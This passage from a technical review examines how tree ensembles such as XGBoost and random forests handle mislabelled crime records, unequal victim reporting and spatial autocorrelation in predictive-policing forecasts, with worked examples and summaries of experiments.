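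*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) tests BrownBoost, an older approach with a non-convex loss. The loss flattens out at very negative margins, so a record the model keeps getting wrong eventually has almost no influence on training.

*ITBoost* (2026) instead tracks whether the model's error on each record is positive or negative from round to round. It assumes that this sign changes more erratically for mislabelled records than for clean ones, and gives those records less weight. The paper excludes structured noise, which tends to produce a stable pattern of errors. If a police force repeatedly enters a default address, for example, the false records look consistent, and a method of this kind would probably treat them as clean.

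### What each setting does to a false record

Users of boosted trees rarely change the algorithm. They change its settings, and a worked case shows what each one does. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, describe a widely used gradient-boosting program in which each leaf corrects the log-odds by

w = −G / (H + λ).

G is the sum of the loss's first derivatives over the rows in the leaf, H is the sum of its second derivatives, and λ is a penalty. Under the logistic loss, a row with predicted probability p adds p − 1 to G if its label is "crime" and p otherwise. In both cases it adds p(1 − p) to H.

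Consider a false "crime" label on a row where the model predicts 2%. It contributes −0.98 to G and 0.0196 to H. The table adds the current default settings of XGBoost one at a time:

| Settings | Correction to the row's log-odds in one round |
|---|---|
| None, row alone in its leaf | +50 |
| Penalty λ = 1 | +0.96 |
| Plus learning rate 0.3 | +0.29 |
| Plus minimum leaf weight 1 | about 0 |

Without protection, a single round makes the model practically certain of a crime. The logistic loss limits the slope, but that is not enough, because the formula divides the slope by a second derivative that is tiny for confident predictions. Friedman and colleagues met the same problem in LogitBoost and capped the value a tree had to fit for any one row.

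The penalty λ removes most of the jump by adding a constant to the denominator. It has little effect on a leaf with thousands of rows, where H is already large. A separate penalty, gamma, blocks any split that reduces the loss by less than a set amount. In a group of 50 rows at 2%, splitting off the one false record reduces the loss by about 0.72. A gamma of 1 would prevent the split, but the default is zero.

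The learning rate shrinks every correction, so the false record moves the forecast only from 2% to about 2.7% in one round. If a tree isolates that record in every round, the forecast still reaches 50% after about 18 rounds, or roughly 185 with a learning rate of 0.03.

In this example, the minimum leaf weight does the most to limit the effect of the false record. XGBoost requires H to be at least 1 in every leaf, which takes 52 rows when the model predicts a 2% chance of crime in each. The false record therefore has to share its leaf with at least 51 others, and one crime in 52 rows is almost exactly the 2% that the model already predicted. For rare crimes, a leaf must cover roughly enough rows for the model to expect one crime among them.

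Two common choices remove this protection. One is to give "crime" rows extra weight to correct for class imbalance. XGBoost's documentation suggests a weight equal to the ratio of negative to positive rows, which is 49 if 2% of rows are crimes. Forecasts then centre near 50%, and each "crime" row, whether its label is right or wrong, contributes about 12 to H, enough to form its own leaf. The other is to model counts with the Poisson loss. In the leaf of 20 cells, the outlier alone then contributes about 3.9 to H, so the default minimum lets a tree isolate it. The forecast for the other 19 cells returns to 2, but any new cell that falls into the outlier's leaf gets a forecast near 40.

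Tree depth limits how precisely a tree can isolate a row. A tree of depth 6, the default, has at most 64 leaves. Shallow trees cannot easily isolate a row in the middle of the data, because that takes a split on each side. Shallow depth gives much less protection against a cell with an extreme input, such as the highest past count in the city, because one split can isolate it.

If row sampling gives each tree a random half of the rows, only about half the trees can build a leaf around the false record, so the record's forecast rises about half as fast. XGBoost also offers a faster sampling scheme that is more likely to pick rows with large errors. Under its formula, the false record would be up to 35 times as likely to enter a tree as its correctly labelled neighbours, so few trees would be trained without it.

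Early stopping, which sets the number of rounds by the score on held-out rows, works together with a low learning rate. If training stops after 10 rounds, a record that needs 18 rounds to reach 50% does not reach it. Long and Servedio's counterexample depends on a booster that takes a full-sized first step, which a low learning rate prevents. Their paper does not prove that small steps are safe, however. Early stopping also requires the held-out rows to have different errors from the training rows. If the same default address appears in both, fitting it improves the score and training continues.

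Robust losses limit the influence of an extreme count. With absolute error, the best prediction for the leaf of 20 cells is the median, which is 2. XGBoost's pseudo-Huber loss, which is curved near zero and almost straight further out, gives about 2.05 at its default setting. But robust losses can work badly when crime is sparse. If 12 of 20 cells have no burglaries and eight have one, the median is zero. Almost every other leaf in the city also has a median of zero, so a model trained with absolute error predicts zero almost everywhere and cannot rank most cells for patrol.

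### Why a random forest reacts differently

A random forest grows its trees independently, so a row that one tree misclassifies gets no extra weight in the others. Each tree is trained on a sample drawn with replacement, which leaves out any given row about 37% of the time. In the other 63% of trees, a false record affects only the leaf where it falls. Adding trees makes the forest's average more stable without increasing the record's influence, whereas adding boosting rounds can keep increasing it.

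A forest of fully grown trees can still memorise false labels. If every leaf contains one row, about 63% of the trees predict the false label for a mislabelled row. The false label has less effect on predictions for other cells, because the leaf's boundaries differ between trees.

Friedman and colleagues describe bagging, which averages trees grown on resampled data, as purely a way to reduce variance. It does not correct errors that the trees share. In the leaf of 20 cells, a tree whose sample misses the outlier predicts 2 and a tree whose sample includes it twice predicts about 6, but the average over many samples returns to 3.9. Similarly, if police under-record crime across a whole district, every tree learns the same undercount.

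### Where the theorems stop short of crime data

Long and Servedio prove that a bad data set exists for each loss and noise rate. They do not estimate how often real data resemble it, and nobody has shown that burglary data do. Before the noise is added, one rule classifies all their examples correctly. No such rule exists for crime, since the same cell under the same conditions can have a burglary on one Friday and none on the next.

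Crime data also has a different kind of noise from the one both sides of the debate assume, in which every label has the same chance of flipping. Diochnos distinguishes this noise from noise that depends on the true class and noise that depends on the individual example. The noise from unreported crime depends on the class, because it turns "crime" into "no crime" and almost never the reverse. If reporting also varies by district, the noise depends on the example too.

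One-way noise can distort the ranking of cells less than the random label flips the theorems assume. Suppose a quiet cell has a 0.1% chance of crime and a busy one 1%, a ratio of ten. If 59% of crimes are missing from the data in both cells, the ratio stays at ten. Flipping 1% of all labels at random raises the two rates to about 1.1% and 2%, a ratio below two. However, uneven reporting between districts can reverse the order of two cells on average, which random flips at a single rate cannot do.

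A real burglary in a cell with a 2% forecast contributes the same −0.98 to G as a false one. Any method that limits the influence of surprising records, whether through a penalty, a cap or a flattened loss, therefore weakens both equally. When crimes are rare, most real records are surprising, so these methods weaken them too.

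## Experiments that corrupt the training labels

Researchers can measure how much wrong labels harm a model by adding the errors themselves. They take data whose labels they trust, change a known share of the training labels, train a model on the result, and test it on unchanged labels. Police records don't allow this directly because nobody has a trusted set of labels for them, so the experiments use data from other fields, simulated crime, or police records with further errors added.

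### Random flips and the early boosting methods

Dietterich (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, built ensembles of C4.5 decision trees in three ways: boosting, bagging (the resampling that random forests also use) and randomization, which varied the program's choices as it grew each tree. Boosting gave the most accurate ensembles when there was little or no label noise, but bagging was much better than boosting when the noise was substantial. Boosting in 2000 meant AdaBoost and its close relatives, which lacked XGBoost's penalties, so the result applies more to HunchLab's algorithm than to current programs.

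For *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, published in 2014, Sunsern Cheamanunkul, Evan Ettinger and Yoav Freund compared two convex boosters, AdaBoost and LogitBoost, with two non-convex ones, BrownBoost and RobustBoost. (Freund had designed both of the non-convex methods and co-invented AdaBoost.) They first used artificial data of the kind Long and Servedio had built to make convex boosters fail, with 1,600 training rows and 200 rounds. The table gives the average error over ten runs, measured against the true labels:

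| Training labels flipped | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |

Nearly all of the increase in the convex boosters' error came with the first 10% of label noise. Making the two classes easier to separate cut AdaBoost's error at 10% noise from 23% to 2%, so even on data designed to be hard for these methods, the harm from noise depends heavily on how easily the classes separate.

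Label noise did much less damage on real data. On Satimage, a public set of satellite-image data, flipping 20% of the labels lowered AdaBoost's AUC from 0.983 to 0.968 with 4,504 training rows. With a quarter as many rows, the fall was twice as large, from 0.976 to 0.946. RobustBoost lost only 0.004 and 0.007 in the same two tests, but on the larger clean set it scored 0.976, slightly below AdaBoost. According to the text, both non-convex methods significantly beat LogitBoost in every setting, but the accompanying table contradicts this for the larger clean set, where LogitBoost scored 0.983.

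BrownBoost and RobustBoost also need an error goal, which is roughly the share of rows the booster may fail to fit. With 20% of labels flipped, BrownBoost was wrong on 34% of the training rows when the goal was 18%, but its error fell to zero when the goal was 22%. The researchers chose the goal automatically by starting at zero and raising it whenever training stalled. The goal would be awkward to set for crime data, because if 2% of rows are crimes, a booster with a goal of 3% can meet it by predicting "no crime" for every row.

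### Current boosting programs

In *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*, Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024) trained XGBoost on four public data sets with up to 60% of the training labels changed. They used symmetric noise, which changes a label to any other class with equal probability, and pair noise, which always changes it to one particular class, such as robbery to theft. With only two classes, the two kinds of noise are the same.

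Their most useful result shows how long a model trains before it learns false labels. They corrupted 10% of the labels in Dry Bean, a set of 13,611 rows in seven classes, and trained the model without early stopping. At first it predicted the true class for most of the mislabelled rows. It predicted the false label as often as the true one after about 95 rounds under symmetric noise and about 60 under pair noise. In a similar run with 30% noise, accuracy on clean test labels fell as training continued, and fell faster under pair noise. These results support early stopping as a defence against random label errors when XGBoost uses its default depth and learning rate.

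They also tried to repair the labels. Four detection methods looked for rows whose labels disagreed with the model, and the program then either deleted or relabelled those rows. With 30% pair noise and early stopping, accuracy on clean test labels was:

| Data set | Rows | No repair | Best repair | Worst repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 48,842 | 85.9% | 86.1% | 85.5% |
| Covertype (forest types) | 581,012 | 76.9% | 74.6% | 72.6% |
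| Breast Cancer | 569 | 90.4% | 93.0% | 90.4% |

Always choosing the more common class in the Adult dataset would give about 76% accuracy, so XGBoost still learned a good deal even though nearly a third of its training labels were wrong. The tables don't include accuracy with clean labels, so they don't show how far each score fell. The breast cancer gain is less impressive than it looks because the percentages fit a test set of 114 cases, which makes the improvement three patients, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

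Label repair made results worse on Covertype, where about 40% of the rows that one detector first marked as mislabelled were labelled correctly. Eisenbürger and colleagues caution that such methods can delete too many rows from small classes, and in a crime table the small class is the rows that record a crime.

Boosting programs also differ in how well they tolerate flipped labels. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), XGBoost started with about the same accuracy as an older gradient-boosting program but was far less robust to flipped labels. LightGBM, another widely used booster, behaved almost identically to XGBoost. XGBoost was slightly more robust than a random forest, which seems to conflict with Dietterich's finding that bagging withstands noise better than boosting. Settings such as tree depth and the number of rounds may explain part of the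 discrepancy.

*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) tested a new booster, RMBoost, with 10% and 20% of labels flipped. RMBoost lost only a little accuracy, and with no labels flipped its accuracy was close to AdaBoost's.

### Altered crime records

Apparently no one has published an experiment that corrupts crime labels and then refits boosted trees. The claim that these models overfit random errors in police records therefore rests on theory and on inference from other kinds of data. That inference could understate or overstate the problem. About 24% of the people in the Adult dataset belong to the smaller class, whereas a crime table with hourly rows may have one crime in tens of thousands of rows, so a few false crime labels could matter more. But false crime labels are probably much less common than missing ones.

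The closest test, in Brantingham's *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, used a different kind of model. Brantingham removed or added between 2% and 20% of crimes in real counts, to imitate officers who downgrade or upgrade offences, and then refitted the model. According to the summary in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), only substantial removals shifted the model's parameters by more than one standard deviation, while additions did so at 10%. This is mildly reassuring about modest under-recording, but even a small shift in the parameters can change the patrol list by reordering cells with similar risks.

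### Unequal reporting in a simulated Bogotá

The most direct evidence on errors that vary by place comes from a simulation in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). The simulation is based on a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people by Bogotá's chamber of commerce. Across the city's 19 urban districts, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of crime in half a year, and 13% to 33% of victims had told the police.

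The experiment had four steps:

1. Generate six years of crime with a self-exciting point process, a model in which each crime temporarily raises the risk of more crime nearby.
2. Delete crimes at random until each district has the number that its population and victimization rate imply. These are the true crimes.
3. Delete more crimes at random, so that each district keeps only the share its residents report.
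4. Fit one forecaster to all the true crimes and another to the reported ones. Each day for 189 days, have both flag the 50 riskiest cells, each a kilometre wide. Together these cells cover 5.7% of the city.

The researchers ran this experiment 50 times. Their forecaster was also a self-exciting point process, similar to the one behind the commercial product PredPol, not a tree ensemble. They chose it because it closely matches the process that generated the data. Few errors could come from using the wrong kind of model, so the difference between the two forecasters would mostly reflect reporting.

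The forecaster trained on all crimes flagged about the right number of cells in every district. The one trained on reported crimes moved patrols towards districts where people call the police:

| District | Victims who report | Cells flagged | Lowest true crime rate in a flagged cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 13% | Too few (20% of the true number) | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 15% | Too few | 0.73 |
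| Kennedy | 28% | Too many (126%) | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 32% | Too many | 0.32 |

The last column gives average expected crimes per cell per day in a simulated population one fortieth of the real size. With complete data, the threshold for flagging a cell was about 0.5 in every district that regularly had hotspots. With reported data, a cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it. The model also flagged too few cells in Engativá, where 20% of victims report crimes, and too many in Antonio Nariño, where 33% do. Kennedy got 3.3 surplus flagged cells a day, and the much smaller Antonio Nariño got 0.64.

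The pattern didn't follow wealth. Usaquén, the district with the lowest reporting rate, is among the richest in Bogotá, and Kennedy is mainly working class. Other cities could differ, so the simulation is better evidence for the mechanism than for which communities it affects.

### From the point process to tree ensembles

Akpinar and colleagues repeated the test with a much simpler forecaster, a moving average of past crime within each cell, and found similar distortions, so the result doesn't depend on the mathematics of self-excitation. But both forecasters use only the place and time of past crimes, while a tree ensemble can also use other inputs.

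Those inputs could make the predictions better or worse. Suppose two cells have the same number of bars and 100 crimes a year each, but residents report 15% of the crimes in one and 30% in the other, so police record 15 and 30. A tree given only the number of bars puts both cells in one leaf and predicts 22.5 for each, which correctly ranks them as equal. If the table also includes last year's recorded crime, as HunchLab's did, another split can separate the cells and predict 15 and 30, which fits the records better but makes the ranking by actual crime worse. A tree could also separate them by income or map coordinates. An ensemble that relies on past counts should therefore reproduce the bias found in Bogotá, though the size of the effect could be quite different.

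Regularization, the penalties and limits that keep a model simple, works against random flips because the rows around a single false label give it little support. It does little against under-reporting across a district, where the lower recorded rate is based on all the district's rows. Suppose 2% of cell-days contain a crime in each of two districts, and residents report 13% of crimes in one and 28% in the other. The recorded rates are then 0.26% and 0.56%. If a model starts from the average of the two, XGBoost's default penalty reduces the correction in a leaf of 100,000 rows by about a quarter of one percent, compared with 98% for the single false record in the earlier worked case.

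Early stopping doesn't help either, because the held-out rows contain the same gap. A penalty strong enough to erase the difference between the districts would also erase real differences of that size.

### Corrections for unequal reporting

To correct for underreporting, Akpinar and colleagues divided each forecast by the district's reporting rate, using the exact rates they had used to delete the crimes. This brought the number of flagged cells in each district closer to the truth, but it was much less successful at picking the right cells. In Usaquén, the rescaled model flagged cells with visibly less crime than the complete-data model required. In Engativá, the correction seemed to move the threshold further from that of the complete-data model.

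Random gaps in reporting within the district explain the failure. A cell in Usaquén with eight crimes has a 33% chance of producing no reports and a 28% chance of producing two or more. Dividing by 0.13 leaves a cell with no reports at zero crimes and raises a cell with two reports to about 15. The corrected district total is right on average, but the correction magnifies random differences in reporting between cells.

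A real police force would also have to estimate reporting rates. If the Bogotá survey had spread its 10,000 respondents evenly, it would have reached about 95 victims in Usaquén. A reporting rate of 13% among 95 people has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the right multiplier could be from about 5 to 16. The survey also groups victims by where they live, but a patrol map has to show where crimes happen, and someone robbed downtown may live ten kilometres away.

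Das, Banerjee and Sun (2025), in *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data*, accounted for missing reports when fitting a point process. Their program simulates crime, deletes events at each district's non-reporting rate and adjusts the simulator to make its output hard for a neural network to distinguish from the recorded data. On simulated Bogotá data, the fitted model identified eight of the ten busiest cells. Across 27 versions of the simulation, it identified about 75% of the busiest cells on average, with a range from 60% to 90%. However, the researchers gave the program the true reporting rates and scored it on hotspots of reported crime. The test therefore doesn't establish that the method would send patrols to places where crime goes unreported.

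Some methods estimate the reporting rates from other data. In *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024) trained a two-branch neural network on 2020 data from Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago. One branch estimates true crime from past records and mobile-phone movements, and the other estimates the reporting rate from census figures such as poverty and unemployment. During training, the network multiplies the two estimates and compares the product with recorded crime. It uses only the first branch to make forecasts.

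Adding a reporting branch to the network reduced disparities between racial and ethnic groups in 69% of comparisons for property crime and 85% for violent crime. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged areas that had crime with the share of crime areas flagged, fell in seven of the eight pairings of city and crime type. For property crime in Minneapolis, it fell from 0.543 to 0.444. Wu and Frias-Martinez point out that they could score predictions only against recorded crime. A correction that successfully flagged areas where crimes go unrecorded would lower that score, but so would a bad correction.

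We can't tell from the data which happened, because 20 recorded crimes fit 100 crimes at a 20% reporting rate as well as 50 crimes at 40%. The network separates the two cases only by assuming which inputs affect crime and which affect reporting. But one input to the "true crime" branch is past recorded crime, which already leaves out unreported crimes.

Repeated reports of the same incident can sometimes supply the missing information. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) covers requests to New York's parks department, which may receive several reports of the same fallen tree. The rate of duplicate reports gives an estimate of how quickly residents report an incident after it happens, without a separate count of incidents. The estimated reporting rates were higher for more hazardous problems and in neighbourhoods with higher incomes and more college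 graduates. This method is harder to apply to burglary, because usually only one household has reason to report each one.

A more modest use of police data is to look for districts whose records seem unusual. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of areas that have similar crime records. An auditor can use an unusual profile to decide where to look, but still needs a survey or other evidence from outside the police to estimate how many crimes are missing from the records there.

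## Tests for spatial patterns the model has missed

Unless the inputs describe location or surroundings, a tree program treats two cells on the same street like two cells at opposite ends of the city. The complaint that tree models ignore spatial autocorrelation covers two problems: the forecasts may miss a pattern that nearby records would have revealed, and the program may count similar rows as independent evidence when it chooses its splits. Mapping the model's errors can reveal the missed pattern.

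### Moran's I

The usual measure of clustering on a map is Moran's I, which compares each cell's value with the values of its neighbours:

I = (n / W) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of cells, xᵢ is the value in cell i and x̄ is the mean. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if cells i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the weights. Two neighbours that are both above average, or both below it, add a positive product. The result is therefore positive when similar values cluster and negative when high values tend to lie beside low ones. If the values are arranged at random, the expected value of I is −1/(n − 1), which is close to zero on a large map.

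Consider two maps of nine cells. Each number is a model's error, the recorded crimes minus the predicted ones:

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| North row | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Middle row | 1, 0, −1 | −1, 1, 0 |
| South row | 0, −1, −2 | 0, −1, −2 |

Both maps contain the same nine errors, which have a mean of zero and squares that add up to 12. The grid has 12 pairs of cells that share a side, and the formula counts each pair twice, so W is 24. On map A, the products of the paired errors add up to 8, or 16 when counted twice, which gives I = (9/24) × (16/12) = 0.5. On map B, the products add up to −2, so I is −0.125, which is the average for nine values arranged at random.

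Both maps have the same mean squared error. On map A, however, the model predicts too little crime in the northwest and too much in the southeast, so an input that distinguished those corners could have improved the forecast.

To check whether a value of I could be due to chance, software shuffles the errors among the cells many times and recalculates I after each shuffle. On a square grid of 10,000 cells, random errors give values of I with a standard deviation of about 0.007. An I of 0.02 would be statistically significant even though the pattern is very weak, so the size of I matters as well as its significance.

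### Testing the errors

If a model's forecasts reproduce the clusters in crime, its errors should have little spatial pattern, so clustered crime alone does not show a fault. The errors need to come from data the model did not train on, because a forest of deep trees can fit its training rows almost exactly.

Sparse data can hide a serious mistake. Suppose a model forecasts 0.02 burglaries a week in every cell, but the true rate is 0.03 in the northern half of the city and 0.01 in the southern half. Moran's I for one week's errors would be only about 0.005 despite this threefold difference, because chance accounts for almost all the variation between cells. If the analyst adds up each cell's errors over a year, Moran's I rises to about 0.21.

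One extreme cell can also hide clustering. If default addresses put 400 extra thefts in the police station's cell, the square of that error greatly increases the denominator of Moran's I, while its products with ordinary errors in neighboring cells change the numerator much less. Local versions of Moran's I, which score each cell separately, help to find such cells, as well as small clusters that the citywide figure can hide.

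A test for clustered errors cannot detect a consistent gap in crime reporting once the model has learned it, because the forecasts then match the records and the errors don't cluster. If a cluster disappears when coordinates are added to the model, the model may only have learned such a gap.

### What correlated rows cost

Correlated rows contain less information than their number suggests. Suppose n cells have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). An average of m independent cells has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

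m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 cells and a correlation of 0.1, m is 100/10.9, or about 9. Adding more cells hardly helps, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here. In a real city the correlation fades with distance, so cells from further away add more information than extra cells from the same few streets.

The evidence for a split can therefore seem much stronger than it is. Suppose a tree separates 100 cells in an old district from 100 in a new one. The old district averages 3.0 burglaries per cell and the new one 2.2, with a standard deviation of 2 within each. If the cells were independent, the gap would be 2.8 times its standard error. With an effective sample size of 9 in each district, the gap is less than one standard error.

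Tree programs don't usually calculate standard errors, but their safeguards against overfitting also depend on the number of rows. For example, 100 cells from one neighbourhood can meet XGBoost's minimum leaf weight as easily as 100 from all over the city.

Inputs that vary between districts, such as income or the age of buildings, are the most likely to be credited with the effects of local influences missing from the data. For example, a split on building age may pick up the effect of a busy station in the old district that the table omits. Importance scores measure how much each input's splits improve the model, so they would attribute the station's effect to building age. Splitting on the day of the week carries less of this risk because it puts rows from every district on both sides, so local influences largely cancel out. Mohammadi and Aslansefat (2026) likewise warn in *Geo-SMILE*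 that an input's apparent importance can reflect where it occurs.

The wrong explanation may not harm forecasts for the same city, because building age still identifies the right district. It matters more if officials use the scores to decide what to change, or if a police force applies the model to a city where old districts have no such station.

### Adding location to the table

The simplest spatial inputs are map coordinates. A tree can split the city into east and west, then split each part into north and south, and so on, until each leaf is a rectangle on the map.

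A spatial lag is instead a weighted average of the values in neighbouring places. If the four adjacent cells had 3, 0, 2 and 3 burglaries last month and are equally weighted, the lag is 2. Analysts can calculate several lags, for instance over the nearest 5, 10 and 15 places. For a crime forecast, the lag has to use past counts because next month's are not yet available.

Eigenvector spatial filters are map patterns calculated from the matrix of neighbour weights, without crime data. The analyst centres the matrix so that its rows and columns average zero, then calculates its eigenvectors, each of which assigns one number to every map cell. The first eigenvector has the highest possible Moran's I and is often a broad gradient across the map. Later ones show progressively finer patches. The analyst adds some of the eigenvectors to the table as inputs, and the trees combine them to approximate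 the spatial pattern in the outcome.

Liu, Kounadi and Zurita-Milla (2022), in *Incorporating Spatial Autocorrelation in Machine Learning Models*, tested lags and filters in random forests. They report reductions of up to 33% in error and up to 95% in the Moran's I of the errors. They used two data sets, neither of which concerned crime. These were zinc levels in 153 soil samples from the Meuse floodplain in the Netherlands and house prices in 20,640 Californian census districts in 1990.

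Spatial lags cut the test error by 4% for zinc and 33% for house prices. Eigenvectors cut it by 10% for zinc but raised it by 3% for house prices. The 33% gain came from an easier task than crime forecasting, because the lag used known prices from surrounding districts in the same period.

The 95% figure needs more caution because Liu and colleagues calculated Moran's I from models fitted to all the data, so it measures the spatial pattern left in training errors. In California, the eigenvector model had the fewest significant local clusters of error, but its test error was higher than that of the forest with no spatial inputs. Less clustering in training errors therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions.

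They also left out a comparison with plain coordinates, which Li and Peng (2025) made in *Can Moran Eigenvectors Improve Machine Learning of Spatial Data?* They invented an outcome whose relation to two inputs varied smoothly across the map, then generated it for a grid of 2,500 cells and for 3,109 US counties. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions explain, on held-out data. For the eigenvectors it shows the best of six versions:

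| Model | Grid, eigenvectors | Grid, coordinates | Counties, eigenvectors | Counties, coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| LightGBM | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Coordinates performed better than eigenvectors in every comparison, even though they add only two columns and the eigenvector versions added between 60 and 200. Li and Peng also show that a single tree eight levels deep can approximate a smooth surface quite well from coordinates alone.

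However, their synthetic patterns suit coordinates, which, as they point out, work poorly when high values alternate with low ones or when a network links distant places. Crime may follow such a network if, for example, offenders travel between stations on the same railway line.

### Changing how the trees fit

Adding spatial inputs does not remove the assumption that rows of data are independent. Saha, Basu and Datta (2020), in *Random forests for spatially dependent data*, explain that random forests make this assumption both when they choose splits by ordinary least squares, which weights rows equally and ignores correlation between them, and when they resample rows.

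Their alternative, RF-GLS, treats the outcome as the sum of three parts: an effect of the inputs, a smooth spatial effect and random noise. It fits each tree by generalised least squares, which minimises

(y − ŷ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − ŷ),

where y holds the outcomes, ŷ the tree's predictions and Σ the expected covariances between rows. If Σ assumes no correlation and equal variances, this is ordinary least squares.

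A leaf with three cells shows the difference. Two adjacent cells have a correlation of 0.9 and 10 burglaries each, while a distant third cell has one burglary. An ordinary tree predicts the average of the three counts, 7. If the tree has only this leaf, generalised least squares predicts 5.6 because it counts the two neighbours together as little more than one cell. It gives each of them a weight of about 0.26 and the distant cell 0.49.

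RF-GLS first transforms the data to remove the expected correlation, then draws random samples for the trees. *Sparse nearest neighbor Cholesky matrices in spatial statistics* (2021) explains that if sampling comes first, as is usual, a sample can include the same row twice. The two copies then have a correlation of 1, and it is unclear what the covariance matrix Σ should be.

In simulations by Saha and colleagues, RF-GLS substantially outperformed ordinary forests on spatially correlated data. It also did better than two other spatial methods. One adds the distances between all the data points as inputs, and did poorly when location had a small effect because the many distance columns crowded out the useful inputs. The other fits an ordinary forest and then interpolates its errors across the map, and did poorly when location had a large effect.

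For yes-or-no labels, forests usually choose splits by Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the labels in a leaf are. *Random forests for binary geospatial data* (2023) notes that this measure has no natural version for correlated rows. The paper extends RF-GLS to yes-or-no labels by using the link between Gini impurity and least squares.

*Gaussian Process Boosting* (Sigrist, 2020) combines boosted trees with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which the correlation between two places depends on the distance between them. A common formula for the correlation is exp(−distance/range). With a range of 500 metres, this gives 0.37 at 500 metres and 0.14 at one kilometre. The method estimates the range and the trees together. Its forecast for a cell is the trees' prediction plus a spatial adjustment, which rises if nearby cells had more crime than the trees predicted.

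The Gaussian process also gives more realistic uncertainty for totals. If the errors in 100 cells were independent, many would cancel in the total. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of errors, the standard deviation of the total error is 3.3 times as large as it would be if they were independent. A model that ignores the correlation could give a reasonable forecast of a district's total but far too narrow a range around it.

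### Crime forecasts with and without spatial information

The most direct test on crime is in Fakhrurrozi's (2019) master's thesis at the University of Twente, *On the Use of Mixed Effects Machine Learning Regression Models*. Fakhrurrozi trained models on data from 2010 to 2016 and used them to predict recorded crime in 248 New York zip codes in 2017. The basic inputs were the month and residents' complaints to the city about matters such as noise, graffiti and blocked driveways.

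The thesis compared ordinary random forests with mixed-effects forests. The ordinary forests received each zip code as a separate yes-or-no input, while the mixed-effects forests estimated adjustments for each zip code and added them to the trees' prediction. Some versions also included crime in neighbouring zip codes a year earlier and a label for whether the zip code had belonged to a local cluster of high or low crime.

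Without the spatial inputs, the mixed-effects forest's R² on monthly data was 10% better than the ordinary forest's. Adding the spatial inputs to the mixed-effects forests gave these results for 2017:

| Forecast period | Spatial inputs | R² | Moran's I of crime | Moran's I of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | No | 0.944 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Month | Yes | 0.959 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Week | No | 0.846 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
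| Week | Yes | 0.879 | 0.51 | 0.05 |

Even without the spatial inputs, the errors were much less clustered than crime itself. The adjustments for each zip code probably account for much of this, because they can capture lasting differences between places without information about which places border each other. The spatial inputs improved accuracy modestly in both cases but substantially reduced the clustering of errors only in the weekly forecasts.

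The comparison cannot isolate the effect of adding information from neighbouring zip codes. The basic inputs included no past crime counts, so the spatial inputs were also the model's only direct information about earlier crime. A zip code's own count from the previous year might have helped as much. Fakhrurrozi also chose different combinations of the other inputs for the versions with and without spatial information.

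Another weakness of the weekly result is that some of the model's zip code adjustments had not settled by the end of training. Sigrist could not get the same mixed-effects forest method to converge in his own experiments, and argues that it is unclear what quantities it converges to. The New York results still show better forecasts for a later year, but the fitted adjustments are not reliable estimates of how zip codes differ.

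A geographical random forest fits a separate forest around each place and blends it with one for the whole city. Yuan, Wang and Summers (2025), in *Comparing the Spatiotemporal Patterns of Crime Incidents based on Time Series Analysis*, tested one on weekly crime in Austin, Texas. For crimes against persons, the best blend gave the local forest a weight of only 0.127 and the citywide forest the rest.

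The blended model's R² was 0.43 for crimes against persons and 0.55 for property crimes, compared with 0.38 and 0.30 for a linear space-time model. Yuan and colleagues did not compare the blended model with a plain random forest, so its advantage could come from the flexibility of trees or the longer crime history the forest used. The small weight on the local models suggests that they added little for crimes against persons.

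### When past counts already contain the map

A November 2026 study of Hull, in northern England, found almost no benefit from including coordinates in the model. Mohammadi and Aslansefat used XGBoost to predict the next month's recorded crime in 168 small census areas. They trained the model on data up to June 2025 and tested it on months from January 2026. Its R² was 0.8952 with coordinates and 0.8957 without them.

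This is because the other inputs also help distinguish one area from another. They included each area's crime counts from recent months, and averages over three and six months. If the city centre has always had more crime than the suburbs, a tree can use these counts to rank it correctly without location data. The table also contained census figures, which vary between areas but stay fixed from month to month, so trees can use a combination of them almost like a name for each area.

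The Hull result shows that a tree model doesn't need coordinates to forecast well. However, Mohammadi and Aslansefat report no Moran's I for the errors, so the errors could still contain a spatial pattern that coordinates did not help the model capture. Their ten candidate models did not include a past-count baseline. A high R² is easier to achieve when areas differ greatly and keep roughly the same ranking, so simple averages of past crime might have scored nearly as well.

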